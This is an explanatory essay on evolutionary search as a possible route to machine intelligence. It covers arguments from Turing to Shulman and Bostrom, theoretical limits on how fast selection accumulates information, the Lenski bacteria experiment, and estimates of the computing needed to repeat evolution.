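# Evolutionary search for machine intelligence: how fast selection on programs could be, and what limits it

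## What is evolutionary search, and why might it produce machine intelligence?

Evolutionary search is a method of design in which a computer starts with a set of candidates, such as programs, neural networks or plans for a machine. It makes altered copies of them, tests the copies, and keeps the better ones as parents of the next set. The method resembles natural selection in outline, which turned simple nervous systems into human brains over hundreds of millions of years without any plan. Since the 1940s, a few mathematicians, roboticists and philosophers have argued that if a blind process produced intelligence, people with computers should be able to do so too, and much faster. One version of this argument is that engineers will design intelligence themselves, and another, which depends on quite different facts, is that they will run selection again on computers.

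### One search, step by step

Suppose the candidates are strings of eight bits, and a string's score is the number of ones in it. The search begins with four random strings and keeps the best two as parents. It then makes four new strings from those parents and repeats.

| Generation | Candidates, with scores | Parents kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01001000 (2), 10010110 (4), 00101001 (3), 00000100 (1) | 10010110 and 00101001 |
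| 2 | 10110110 (5), 10000110 (3), 10101001 (4), 00101000 (2) | 10110110 and 10101001 |
| 3 | 10111110 (6), 10110100 (4), 11101001 (5), 10111001 (5) | 10111110 and either string with 5 |

The rule that counts the ones is the *fitness function*. Applying it once to one candidate is an *evaluation*, and the table contains twelve. A *generation* is one round of variation, evaluation and selection. A *variation operator* makes new candidates out of old ones. Most of the strings in the table come from mutation, which flips one random bit of a parent, but the last comes from recombination, which joins the first half of one parent to the second half of the other. The *search space* is everything the encoding can express, here 2⁸ or 256 strings.

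In a space this small, selection hardly matters, because twelve strings drawn at random would include one with six or more ones about 85% of the time. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, yet a search that starts from a string that is half ones, flips one random bit at a time, and keeps each flip that raises the score reaches the all-ones string after about 450 evaluations on average. If the fitness function instead gives one point to the all-ones string and nothing to any other, the space is the same size, but a flip raises the score only when it produces the all-ones string, so the search can do no better than guess among the 10³⁰ strings. The arrangement of scores over the search space is called the *fitness landscape*, and it can affect the number of evaluations needed far more than the size of the space does.

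Real searches keep this basic structure. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) lists four steps: sample parents, mutate or cross them, score the offspring, and select the next population. The details of selection vary. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) describes a loop in which only the top fifth of the population can become parents, a candidate's chance of being chosen is proportional to its score, and output that the computer cannot parse scores zero. In *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026) explain that some searches occasionally accept a worse candidate and keep a separate record of the best one so far. The same tutorial describes how designers used to write variation operators by hand, whereas in a growing class of methods a language model reads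 the parent and writes the altered version.

### The contrast with gradient descent

Developers typically train large language models, including today's leading AI systems, by a different method called gradient descent. These models are long lists of numbers called parameters. Gradient descent uses derivatives to calculate which way to change each parameter to reduce the model's error, then changes them all slightly, so a model with a billion parameters gets a billion separate corrections at each step. In evolutionary search, each evaluation gives one score for the whole candidate and doesn't show which parts contributed to it. But evolutionary search doesn't need derivatives, so it can work on the text of a program, where changing one character may break it, or with a test whose only results are pass and fail.

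A family of methods called evolution strategies sits between the two. The search makes *n* copies of a model with parameters θ, adds random noise εᵢ to each copy, scores each copy as Fᵢ, and then shifts the parameters towards the noise that scored well:

θ(new) = θ + (α / nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

Here σ is the size of the noise and α the size of the step. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, proved that for a broad class of fitness functions the expected step approaches the true gradient as models grow, provided σ shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of parameters. Scores alone can therefore recover the slope that gradient descent computes directly, but this takes many evaluations. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, cite theory that the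 number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters for general non-smooth problems. They add that the number of steps depends on the difficulty of the underlying problem, which a bigger network need not raise. Early evolution strategies stayed at around a million parameters, according to *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), and only recent versions compete with gradient-based methods in adjusting language models.

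### From Turing to Chalmers

In a 1948 report, published only after his death, Alan Turing described a "genetical or evolutionary search" for combinations of genes, with survival value as the criterion (quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming). He returned to the subject in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) because he worried about how long it would take to write an intelligent program by hand. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years, and "some more expeditious method" seemed desirable.

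Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and educating it. Nobody would get the child machine right the first time, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. In present terms, an *outer loop* selects among learners, and each learner learns in an *inner loop*. "The survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages," Turing wrote, and he expected an experimenter to be faster. The experimenter could use intelligent judgement to spot an advantage sooner, and after tracing the cause of a weakness, could probably think of the kind of mutation that would cure it, whereas natural mutations are random.

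Language models now let researchers test the second of these hopes. In the methods that Chacón Sartori and colleagues survey, the instructions to the model may include a plain-language diagnosis of why the current candidate has stopped improving. They write that whether such a diagnosis improves the search depends on the task and must still be tested. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He had tried to teach one child machine, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

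Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford University, argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that intelligence cannot be a fluke, because it evolved several times. Large brains and clever behaviour arose separately in vertebrates and in molluscs such as the octopus, and crows solve problems with brain regions that mammals lack. He compared machine intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and once engines were powerful enough, people overtook the birds within decades. He estimated that computers fell short of nervous systems by a factor of about a million, and that electronics could close the gap in ten years. A revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), argues that if a thing has evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.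 Moravec also held that culture and technology work in essentially the same way as biological evolution, by trying many possibilities and combining the successes, but orders of magnitude faster.

Even if machine intelligence is possible, more computing power may not be enough to produce it. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, objects that the ideas then current in artificial intelligence might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. It also holds that existing computers could already reach human level if programmed well enough. On that view, the main obstacle is finding the right program.

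One worry is that engineers might find machine intelligence only by evolution's own method. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* presents an imagined objector who says that evolution spent billions of generations on birds, so people may have to breed flying machines too, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. The essay replies with historical data showing that a forecaster who expected aeroplanes once engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle would have been right. The objector was therefore wrong about flight, but flight is only one case, and Moravec chose it because it had turned out well.

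In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution did so, people can produce it in machines before long, by which he means within centuries. He supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, and people have both. Critics could reply, he notes, that evolution had supernatural help, relied on nonmechanical processes, needed a history too intricate to reproduce, or had enormous luck. To clarify the argument, he adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second much easier to grant, but it makes the first a stronger claim than the plain biological fact, because anyone who suspects extraordinary luck can now deny it. Chalmers says only that the argument makes a prima facie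 case. He treats artificial evolution as one possible route to machine intelligence, alongside brain emulation, direct programming and machine learning. Unlike Moravec, he thinks the main bottleneck is software.

### The two arguments apart

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, noticed that this tradition had been running two arguments together. They call the first the argument from problem difficulty. It goes roughly as follows:

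1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building its equal is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

"Non-hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. The fact that evolution produced intelligence on Earth does not establish this by itself, because any species able to ask the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, however rare such planets are.

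Shulman and Bostrom see little difficulty with the first and fourth steps. The third is harder to defend than it looks, because the evolutionary record contains no evidence about the skill of engineers. Confidence in engineers needs other grounds, and a reader with enough of it doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since such engineers would also solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, offers a more modest reading on which evolution's success sets an upper bound on difficulty. People search with theory, planning and foresight, which has let them achieve things that would be hard for evolution, such as supersonic flight and nuclear fission. He grants that the speed-up may vary from problem to problem. Evolution can even have the advantage. It has filled the wild with animals that feed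 and reproduce themselves, and Shulman and Bostrom note in a footnote that robots that did the same would be difficult to make.

Their argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two steps and replaces the rest. It adds the premise that computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed on the way to human intelligence. It concludes that people who run evolutionary algorithms on those computers will get comparable results, including human-level intelligence. They would not have to understand how intelligence works, but they would need a very large amount of computing and a good fitness function. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the fitness function is typically the component that takes the most computation. To score a candidate for intelligence, the computer plausibly has to simulate its development, learning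 and thinking. The alternative is a *proxy test*, an evaluation that takes little computation and stands in for the ability wanted.

They estimated that repeating evolution's neural computation without shortcuts would remain infeasible even after another century of growth in computing power. The argument therefore depends on how much waste a deliberate search can avoid, and they found no good basis for estimating that. They doubted that the savings would be large enough, so they had to rely on the argument from problem difficulty.

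| Premise | Argument that needs it | Questions that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving intelligence was non-hard | Both | Was it a rare accident on Earth? |
| What is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers | Problem difficulty | Can AI systems speed up the search by designing their successors? Does the growth of intelligence across human generations show how quickly accumulated knowledge can outrun genes? |
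| Computers can soon match evolution's cumulative search | Evolutionary algorithms | Why might selection work faster on programs? How much computing would it take? What does each test cost? Can selection find its way through the space of programs? What have such searches achieved? |

An impressive model trained by gradient descent is evidence about what engineers can do, and it strengthens the argument from problem difficulty. It provides very little evidence about whether selection on programs would have produced a comparable model.

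### Three meanings of "faster"

Much of the appeal of evolution on computers is that it would be faster than natural evolution. "Faster" can mean less calendar time, fewer generations, or less total computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). In the eight-bit example, running the tests on four computers in parallel would cut their calendar time to about a quarter, but the search would still take three generations and twelve evaluations.

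Experiments with evolution strategies show that one method can take far less time than another while needing more data and about the same computation. Salimans and colleagues trained networks to play Atari games and compared them with A3C, a standard gradient-based method. On most games, evolution strategies needed between three and ten times as much data to match A3C. For the same amount of data, they needed roughly a third of the computation, because they skip the backward pass that computes gradients. The work spread easily over many processors, because each one had to send the others only a single score. One-hour runs used about as much computation as the published one-day runs of A3C, with better results on 23 games and worse on 28.

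The number of generations can fall while the work in each one grows. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, Sarkar and colleagues ran their method for 618 updates on one processor, generating 1,024 answers in parallel. The gradient-based method they compared it with made 915 updates but could generate only 64 answers at a time.

In their computing premise, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether hardware could perform as much optimisation as natural selection needed, but within a human timescale. They also hoped to reduce the total computation by avoiding evolution's waste, and thought the saving might have to reach thirty orders of magnitude. Neither change necessarily reduces the number of generations, which sets a separate limit on speed. A generation cannot begin until the computer has scored its parents, so a search takes at least the number of generations multiplied by the length of one evaluation,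 however many processors it has. One evaluation takes a couple of decades for human beings. It may take a few milliseconds for a short program, and weeks or months for a model that must learn something before it can be tested.

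## Why could selection work faster on programs than on organisms?

If a human generation takes 25 years, 40,000 generations take a million years. A computer that completes one generation per second gets through 40,000 in about eleven hours, which is nearly 800 million times as fast. This advantage is smaller for larger candidate programs, because they take longer to train. If each candidate is a model that has to train for a month before anyone can test it, 40,000 generations take about 3,300 years, only 300 times as fast as human reproduction. The candidates most likely to show anything like human intelligence also take the longest to train.

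### What 82,500 generations did for bacteria

Bacteria can also go through several generations a day. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started growing twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks of sugary liquid, and his successors were still running the experiment in late 2025. According to *Evolution Under A Microscope* (2025), someone moves one percent of the previous day's culture into fresh liquid every day. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold to fill the flask again, which takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100). The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025) reports more than 12,000 of these transfers and says the bacteria reached generation 80,000 on 7 August 2024. They had reached generation 82,500 by late November 2025, according to the project's *Return of the coli* (2025).

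Eighty thousand human generations would take two million years. The Texas Scientist's *A 75,000–Generation Contrast* likens the change in the bacteria to the difference between people today and ancestors of 1.5 million years ago who were just learning to control fire. The number of generations is comparable, but the bacteria have changed much less than this suggests. They grow faster in their flasks but are still *E. coli*. Their best-known new ability is feeding on citrate, which was in the liquid from the start but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that one of the twelve populations had acquired this ability by generation 31,500, after the equivalent of thirteen years of daily transfers. The other eleven had not acquired it after a similar number of generations.

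In 2024 the laboratory happened to catch a mutation spreading through another population. Alexa Morton, who managed the daily transfers, grew samples on plates where a harmless mutation turns colonies from white to red. She found one red colony among a hundred or so white ones at generation 80,000, about equal numbers at 80,500, and only red at 80,767. The colour makes no difference to growth in the flasks, so the red mutation must have spread because it was in the same genome as a useful one. The useful mutation seems to have given its carriers an advantage of roughly one percent per generation. At that rate it took hundreds of generations to displace its competitors, whereas an experimenter working with programs can delete every candidate but the best after one generation.

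### Waste that a deliberate search can avoid

Shulman and Bostrom list the ways in which natural selection is inefficient as a method for producing intelligence. Many of these inefficiencies arise because it never selected for intelligence as such. A cleverer animal leaves more descendants only if the benefits of its cleverness outweigh the drawbacks, and brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. Where most animals die young, a greater ability to learn has little time to help them. Weak selection for intelligence also means that each improvement spreads slowly, which delays later improvements that build on it. An experimenter can score candidate programs on problem-solving alone. How much this speeds up the search depends on having a test that measures intelligence, and tests that take little computation may measure something easier.

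Natural selection also produced many traits besides intelligence. Immune systems and parasites have been evolving against each other for as long as both have existed, and the molecules that supply cells with energy had to evolve before there were any nervous systems. Computers run on electricity, so programs don't need to evolve a metabolism. But some evolutionary races may have been useful. If early humans competed for mates and allies by outwitting each other, that competition selected for intelligence, and an experimenter who removed all rivalry from the search might have to put some of it back.

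A natural population can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers would notice this and could make the search explore more widely, or arrange the tests in a smooth progression from easy to hard, which organisms don't get.

Selection can also be harsher on programs than on organisms. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued that a better gene can replace an old one only as carriers of the old gene die or fail to breed and carriers of the new one make up the numbers. A review essay in Inference gives the simplest case, in which each carrier of a new mutation can leave ten offspring. By the second generation there may be 100 carriers, who take the places of about 100 individuals who would otherwise have been born. A species can't change that fast unless it can produce that many surplus young. Haldane thought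 this requirement was "perhaps the main" factor determining the speed of evolution. It hardly applies to programs, since an experimenter can discard 999 of 1,000 candidates and replace them with copies of the remaining one in a moment.

Computers can also copy a program without errors, so a search can keep an unaltered copy of its best candidate, try drastic changes on other copies, and lose only some computing time when they fail. A species, by contrast, runs a strong risk of extinction above about six mutations per genome per generation, according to a model of the stability of essential proteins by Eugene Shakhnovich and his colleagues, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Speed limit found on rate of evolution* (2007). A search can also keep a record of its failures. Shulman and Bostrom observe that natural selection keeps producing mutations that have been reliably lethal before, and doesn't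 use statistical similarities between the effects of different mutations. If deleting a certain kind of instruction has broken fifty programs, an engineer can set the variation operator to stop deleting it.

Animals pass on genes, but their young have to learn most things from scratch. Engineers can copy a trained model's parameters, so a descendant can start with everything its parent learned. If this cuts training from a month to a day, the 40,000 generations take 110 years instead of 3,300. But the descendant's design has to be similar enough to its parent's for the copied parameters to work. Copying parameters also makes it harder to choose between designs in the outer loop, because a candidate may score well because its ancestors had a lot of training rather than because its own design is good at learning.

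Finally, changes to a program need not be random, because an engineer or a language model can choose them. Unlike harsher selection or faster copying, this adds knowledge that selection did not have to supply.

### How much one round of selection can do

If an experimenter keeps a fraction *f* of the candidates in a round, that round applies log₂(1/*f*) bits of selection. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so keeping half of them is one bit, keeping one in eight is three bits, and keeping one in a thousand is about ten.

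This measures how severe the selection is. How much better the survivors are depends on how the scores vary. Suppose the scores of *N* candidates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure them in standard deviations from the mean. Write *M* for the average score of the best candidate over many repetitions. For any positive number *t*, the exponential of *t* times the best score can't exceed the sum of the same exponentials for all *N* candidates, and from this it follows that

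exp(*tM*) ≤ *N* × exp(*t*²/2), and so *M* ≤ (ln *N*)/*t* + *t*/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when *t* = √(2 ln *N*), where it equals √(2 ln *N*). The best of *N* candidates is therefore on average at most √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the mean, and the true average is a little lower.

| Candidates | Bits applied by keeping only the best | Ceiling, √(2 ln *N*) | Average score of the best |
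|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 6.4 | 6.1 |

Going from a thousand candidates to a million multiplies the evaluations by a thousand and raises the best score by about 1.6 standard deviations. A second round would add much more if the best candidate's children score as well as their parent on average and vary as widely as the first batch did. Two rounds of a thousand candidates would then reach about 6.5 standard deviations above the first batch's average with 2,000 evaluations, which beats a single round with a billion. Harsh selection saves generations but takes more evaluations. Ten rounds of choosing between two candidates apply the same ten bits of selection as choosing the best of a thousand, but they take 20 evaluations instead of 1,000.

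The assumption about the children is generous, though. Most random changes to a good design make it worse, so the children's average tends to fall below the parent's score, and selection has to make up that loss before it gains anything. If the children average three standard deviations below their parent, the best of a thousand is only 0.2 above it, and the best of two is nearly always a step backwards. In that situation a large population may be the only way to make progress at all. (In sexual species there is a further loss, because the young inherit only part of what made their parents exceptional.)

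### The dispute over speed limits

In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that selection can put about one bit of useful information into a genome per generation. In 1995 Robert Worden published a limit on this rate that he said also held for sexual species, and he restates and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022).

Worden counts only information that shows up in an organism's body or behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and after many generations all of them have blue, the species has gained one bit. It gains another if its members' weights, which used to vary by 10 kilograms either way, come to vary by only 5. His limit for a species in which each pair has *n* offspring is about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation, averaged over a long time. That is three bits for sixteen offspring per pair, and one bit for four. The limit applies to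 all the traits under selection combined, so any one trait typically gains a small fraction of a bit per generation.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones, as in the eight-bit example of evolutionary search. The population doubles in each generation and the better half survives. He found that the population gains up to roughly one bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √*G* bits with recombination.

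If each member of a population has a million bits set at random, the number of good bits averages about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The top half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of selection adds about 400 good bits. Without recombination, the survivors soon all descend from a few ancestors, the variation is used up, and the population has to wait for new mutations. Recombination keeps combining good bits from different parents in new ways, so the spread of scores stays wide and the next round can add another 400 or so.

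Some of the disagreement is about what to count. After that first round each position is good with a probability of 50.04%, so an observer still knows almost nothing about any of them. By the usual measure of information, which Watkins applies to a very similar model in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, the whole genome has gained only about half a bit. But the total grows with the square of the shift from 50%. If the population is so large that chance never eliminates a good bit, and each generation shuffles thoroughly, nearly every position is good after about 2,000 generations, a gain of a million bits at an average of 500 per generation. MacKay's rate is right for his model in the long run, even if the first generation gains no more than Kimura would have allowed.

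Worden objects mainly to the model's assumption of additive fitness, which he calls "absurd". A protein folds as a whole, so nobody can improve it by switching its building blocks one at a time and adding up the benefits. A chain of chemical reactions needs every one of its enzymes, so fitness is more like a product than a sum, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. In a brain, cells of one type must connect to the right cells of another type and to no others.

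Worden also gives an example of how long improvements take to spread. Suppose a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. The odds against all 40 bits arising together by chance are about a trillion to one, so the organ has to evolve in steps, say ten steps of four bits, each worth 2%. One individual in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and with a 2% advantage those individuals need about 130 generations to grow to half of the population. Ten steps take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. The red *E. coli* colonies spread at a similar pace. Worden can see how sex might help a new trait to arise, but not how it could help the trait to take over. He says that neither this argument nor his 1995 derivation is rigorous.

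The example is weaker than it looks, because each step in it has to follow the one before. In MacKay's model, selection is fast because thousands of small improvements spread at the same time, and recombination lets them end up in the same descendants. This is plausible for a trait like height, which depends on thousands of genes with small and roughly independent effects, but it is a poor model of a new organ whose parts are useless separately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, pointed out in 2007 that nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation, which also counts against MacKay's model.

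Interactions between genes can greatly change the result of selection. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) compares two extremes for a bacterium with five million sites in its genome. If the sites don't interact, selection eventually finds the best possible genome, changing about three quarters of a random starting sequence. If the effect of every site depends on every other, selection stops at a local optimum after about 17 beneficial mutations, having changed only about one site in 300,000. In both cases any further single change would make the population worse, so by that measure the two look equally well adapted.

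Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They define the information in a population by comparing how it evolves under selection with how it would have evolved under mutation and chance alone. If selection makes no difference to the likely outcomes, it has contributed nothing. The gain in one generation is then at most

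*k* × *N* × *C* bits,

where *N* is the size of the population and *k* is the number of parents that selection picks for each offspring, one for asexual and two for sexual reproduction. *C* is the cost of selection. To calculate it, take each genotype's share of the population, multiply by its relative fitness and by the base-two logarithm of that fitness, and add up the results. When a breeder keeps a fraction *f* and discards the rest, each survivor has a relative fitness of 1/*f*, and *C* comes to log₂(1/*f*), the bits of selection defined above. A sexual population of 1,000 whose better half breeds can therefore gain at most 2,000 bits per generation.

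This is far above Kimura's and Worden's limits because, according to Hledík and colleagues, the older results left out chance. In a finite population, chance constantly moves gene frequencies up and down, and slight selection on a great many genes can bias the outcomes at very little cost. In their model, a unit of cost yields up to *N* bits when selection is weak. At the other extreme, a breeder who lets only the carrier of one good gene reproduce makes the gene take over immediately, but gains just one bit per unit of cost.

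The proof needs fewer assumptions than MacKay's calculation. It covers the standard models of population genetics, in which the population stays the same size and its next state depends only on its present one, and it doesn't assume that fitness is additive. But it gives only an upper limit, and real populations may fall far below it. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 with a very low cost of selection could in theory gain 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong, which would have raised the cost, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

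They also show that when selection is weak, *C* is proportional to the variance in fitness. In a related result, the mathematician John Baez (2017) shows in *Information Geometry (Part 16)* that the square of the rate at which a population learns information equals the variance of its fitness, so a population of any size learns nothing if all its members are equally fit.

### Keeping what selection has gained

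Mutation constantly damages working genes, and some selection goes into repairing the damage. In the blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this limits how much genetic information selection can maintain. By his estimate, mammals get about one bit of selection per generation. Removing a harmful mutation takes one death even if the mutation is mild, because a mild one spreads to more individuals before it kills one of them. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in a hundred million, so selection can maintain at most about a hundred million meaningful bases. At two bits per base, the design of a human being can take up at most about 25 megabytes.

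Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, but its results did not match. In the program, each pair of parents had four children and the better half of the population survived. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote it in another programming language and reported that the amount of information a population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, not the simple inverse. If that held generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of the post and advised readers to stop citing the calculation.

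Yudkowsky's *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* later identified the probable error. Even if one mutation causes one death, that death can remove many mutations, since the individuals who carry the most are the likeliest to die. If the average individual carries *m* harmful mutations and mating is random, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about √*m* mutations. Eliminating the worse half removes about √*m* mutations per genome in each generation, far more than one. The summary leaves open whether Worden's limit is wrong or rests on extra conditions. It also says the calculation's failure doesn't show that the human genome holds more than 25 megabytes.

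Watkins had derived the same inverse-square law by imagining a prisoner, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies in her cell. She releases the last generation, and her friend Bob catches one fly and decodes the message from its genome. The length of the longest message she can send measures how much information selection can put into a single genome. For a mutation rate *u* per position, Watkins calculated that this length grows with 1/*u*² if the flies reproduce sexually and with (log *N*)/*u* if they reproduce asexually. At a rate of one in a thousand, his formulas give about 115,000 bits with sexual reproduction, and about 700 for an asexual population that keeps its genomes identical.

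To get the larger figure, Alice has to spread her message thinly over an extremely long genome, so that no single position matters much. Watkins suggests that genetic algorithms, a family of evolutionary searches, might also do best with long genomes of this kind. A neural network with a billion parameters is a better fit than the text of a program, which is too fragile. When researchers use evolution strategies on such networks, each update draws on all the copies at once, much as every child in Watkins's model of reproduction is a mixture of the whole parent population.

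### Which limits apply to programs

The limits that come from animal bodies mostly disappear for programs. Worden's limit depends on the number of offspring per pair, which an experimenter can make as large as they like for programs. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and Watkins's formulas concern the damage done by copying errors, which a search avoids if it keeps exact copies of its best candidates. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects that Worden's figure rises with the logarithm of the selection pressure, which has no narrow bound in theory, and that he leaves out cultural inheritance and genetic engineering. Both objections are stronger for programs than for animals, although the logarithm rises slowly. Ten bits per generation requires about a thousand candidates for every survivor, and twenty bits requires about a million.

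Selection on programs, like selection on organisms, can't extract more information than the tests provide. Hledík and colleagues note that the natural measure of effort in a genetic algorithm is the number of evaluations, and that their ceiling is proportional to it. Dividing the ceiling by the population size leaves *k* × log₂(1/*f*) bits per evaluation, so with two parents and the better half surviving, each evaluation can contribute at most two bits. A bigger population allows more evaluations at once, and so fewer generations, but it doesn't raise this figure. Real searches usually get less out of each test. The search for 100 ones described earlier took about 450 evaluations to find one string out of 2¹⁰⁰, or 0.22 bits per evaluation.

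Losing diversity also limits selection on programs. Hledík and colleagues cite breeding research showing that selection beyond a certain strength brings faster gains at first but smaller gains in the long run, because it removes variation that later generations would have needed. A programmer who keeps only the top candidate runs into the same problem. Worden's objection to additive fitness applies just as strongly to programs, since most of them tolerate a missing part no better than a chain of enzymes does.

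The dispute about how fast natural selection worked also affects how hard evolution would be to match, because slower selection can have built less. Worden supposes, as an illustration, that brains received a tenth of a bit per generation, which makes 4,000 bits over the last 40,000 human generations. A search that keeps the best of a thousand candidates gains at most ten bits per generation, so it would need at least 400 generations to gain as much. Those would take seven minutes at one second each, or 33 years at a month each. If natural selection instead came near the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues allow in theory, and a tenth of that went to brains, the total would be 2.4 million bits. The same search would then need at least 240,000 generations, or 20,000 years of month-long training runs.

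Even by Worden's figures, 4,000 bits would cover only the last million years of evolution, and the search would have to start from the brain of an early human. He estimates that the whole design of an animal brain contains at most about ten million bits, gained over 100 million generations at a tenth of a bit each. At ten bits per generation, a search starting from nothing would need at least a million generations to gain that much. That would take twelve days if each generation took one second, but more than 80,000 years if each took a month.

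These calculations assume that all the information comes from selection, as it does when variation is random. The results are very different if the variation operator already contains information about good designs. Random variation would produce Worden's 40-bit sense organ about once in a trillion attempts. If an engineer or a language model proposed the right design once in a hundred attempts, selection would have to supply fewer than seven of the 40 bits, and a few hundred evaluations would probably suffice. None of the speed-limit theorems restricts how good such proposals can be.

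## How much computing would it take to repeat what evolution did?

Counting generations gives a minimum time for a search, but not the amount of hardware it needs. Several researchers have estimated the hardware by treating the activity of every nervous system that ever existed as the computing that evolution required. The best-known estimate, Ajeya Cotra's from 2020, is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The largest known AI training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to the research institute Epoch AI, which equals about fifty seconds of evolution at the rate Cotra assumed.

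### Counting neurons

Since scoring a candidate for intelligence plausibly means simulating its brain, Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, which gives 10²⁴ neurons in total. This assumption is generous, because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They then added a factor of ten for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans), and reached 10²⁵. Humans add a negligible number, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

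The amount of computing needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of neural evolution in one year, so their answers are in operations per second. Multiplying these by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷, gives the total number of operations.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to run a billion years in one | Total FLOP |
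|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵⁰ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom's paper gives a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be 10³⁴, a thousand times higher, probably because of an arithmetic error. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds fifteen orders of magnitude and reaches 10³¹, so by the printed figure a century would have been just about enough. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that it would not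 be, which is right for the corrected figure, since reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years. Reaching 10⁴⁴ would take nearly 190.

### The evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to know how much computing would be enough to train a transformative model, meaning one whose effect on the world would be at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. She was working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and she used several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. The evolution anchor multiplies three numbers:

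10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

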